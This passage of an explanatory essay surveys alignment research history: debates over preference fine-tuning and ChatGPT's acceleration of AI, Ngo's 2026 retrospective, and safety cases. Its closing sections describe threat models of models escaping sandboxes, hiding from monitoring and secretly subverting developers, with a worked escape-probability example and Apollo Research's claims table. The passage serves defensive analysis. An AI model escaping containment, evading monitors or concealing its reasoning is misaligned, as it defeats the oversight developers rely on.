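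"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020), which Christiano co-wrote, reports a fairer test of whether imitation works as well as training on feedback. The model trained on feedback produced much better summaries than a model about ten times larger trained only to imitate. But the larger model had imitated human-written summaries rather than its own highest-rated ones, and summarising is a narrower task than conversation.

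Habryka and Christiano also tried to estimate the harm. Habryka thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this absurd at first but accepted it after learning that Habryka was counting total investment of $200–500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI. Both figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and preference fine-tuning was one part of the product.

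Anyone who cites ChatGPT as a triumph of the iterative approach has to take a side in the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka. If Christiano is right, its popularity is weak evidence for the method he helped invent. If Habryka is right, the method worked very well but also sped up the race that many safety researchers wanted to slow.

Christiano made one concession that bears more directly on research method. He had meant preference fine-tuning to lead to debate and to schemes that break hard questions into easier ones, and had expected these to start working in an interesting way on one of the smaller GPT-3 models. His estimate of the model size needed was off by about a factor of 100. He thought the best argument against the impact of his work was that he could have waited for others to develop preference fine-tuning and meanwhile studied approaches that work better at small scale.

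### Ngo's retrospective

On 9 August 2026, Ngo published *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* on LessWrong. He argued that the alignment community had set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and had mostly done the opposite. He partly blamed a habit he called "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up pushing hard towards it. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), a response, quotes his list of current strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes, which includes building automated alignment researchers.

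Two weeks later, the sequel applied this to preference fine-tuning. Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a theory of how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves. In Ngo's account, the engineering that followed soon had little connection to those theories. He thought someone trying only to make AI more capable would have done very little differently in the papers leading to InstructGPT.

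Ngo nevertheless thinks Christiano's forecasts were good. Christiano had expected AI to advance more gradually than Yudkowsky did, and had taken seriously the possibility of building general AI without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. On this view, a researcher can be right about how AI will develop and still choose research that makes things worse. Ngo now favours having companies build neural networks as before while researchers use a theory of agents to align them, a combination he thinks Christiano's framework excluded.

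One commenter objected that capabilities are much easier to advance than alignment. If so, the outcome may not show that anyone made a mistake. Another asked what the ratio of alignment to capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly worked on alignment.

Wei Dai thought Ngo had been too kind to MIRI, which in about 2013 had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. Dai believed MIRI still had that aim in 2016, though his evidence was the lack of a clear retraction and a former MIRI researcher's recollection. Ngo doubted Dai's description of the plan, but argued that it would have "failed gracefully" anyway, because its first step was to solve the theory, and a team that got stuck there would not have built anything dangerous.

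This is one of the better arguments for theory first, and it doesn't require the theory to succeed. It holds only if the people who fail are willing to stop and if their partial results don't help anyone else build AI faster. One commenter pointed out that if conceptual progress is as powerful as Ngo believes, theory could accelerate capabilities too. Ngo admitted that he had not yet explained why it wouldn't.

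The old disagreement about whether intelligence has a simple theory also came back. A commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated to have a theory like those in physics. Someone, apparently Ngo, replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Someone who had helped create MIRI's theory of how agents cooperate was more modest, calling the field extremely fun but doubting that it had much to do with the AI systems companies are now developing.

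### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Russell has continued to work on assistance games. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, have moved furthest from their old programme. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with anything like current methods, and call for an international halt to its development.

Shah led a 2025 Google DeepMind paper on technical safety whose plan assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps relative to the resources put into it, which would give developers time to find problems and respond. Christiano's case for learning from earlier failures depends on a similar assumption. Ngo reports that Christiano now takes seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving its own software, which would leave less time for such learning.

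In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, wrote that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications. He thinks iteration works but is improving alignment too slowly to match the rising stakes.

### Safety cases

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has asked for more than good test results before continuing its most advanced training. After the Hugging Face break-in, it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it did smaller runs and checked its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it was also gathering "more evidence of alignment". In September, it proposed that new training should have a safety case.

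Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and the idea had already appeared in AI. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment to an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the developer has reduced them to acceptable levels.

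A safety case needs both argument and evidence, because tests of separate safeguards don't show how the safeguards work together. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 10, its sandbox fails one time in 100, and monitoring misses one attempt in 20. If these events are independent, an unnoticed escape happens once in 20,000 runs. But a model clever enough to break the sandbox may also be good at hiding. If monitoring misses half of the attempts that break the sandbox, an unnoticed escape happens once in 2,000 runs. Each safeguard could have passed its own test in both situations, so the safety case has to give a reason to expect the lower rate.

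OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now works. A model is used first in a sandbox, then by employees, and then by the public, and it needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but admits that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

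It has also asked four outside organisations to examine some of its claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess. Subversion here means a model secretly working against its developers' intentions.

| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | An argument about what the rewards encouraged, checked against training data and records |
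| Strong tests do not draw out subversion | Test results |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | Monitoring records |
| People could detect the reasoning behind it | Tests of the monitoring, and an argument that models can't reason about it unseen |

The first claim comes closest to what theorists had asked for, an explanation of why a design should behave well. It is still far from a proof, and it concerns particular models and training runs, not a method that would work for any future machine. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give them the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

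OpenAI resumed its frontier training on 1 October, as Jaspreet Singh of Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026). Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Such discoveries can show that a premise of a safety case is false in time to fix it.

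Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the evidence has to come from smaller runs and earlier models, and anyone relying on it has to explain why it will apply to the next one. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether anyone can safely make that inference. OpenAI keeps new models away from the internet, which makes its case depend less on the answer during training, but it needs an answer before it releases a model.
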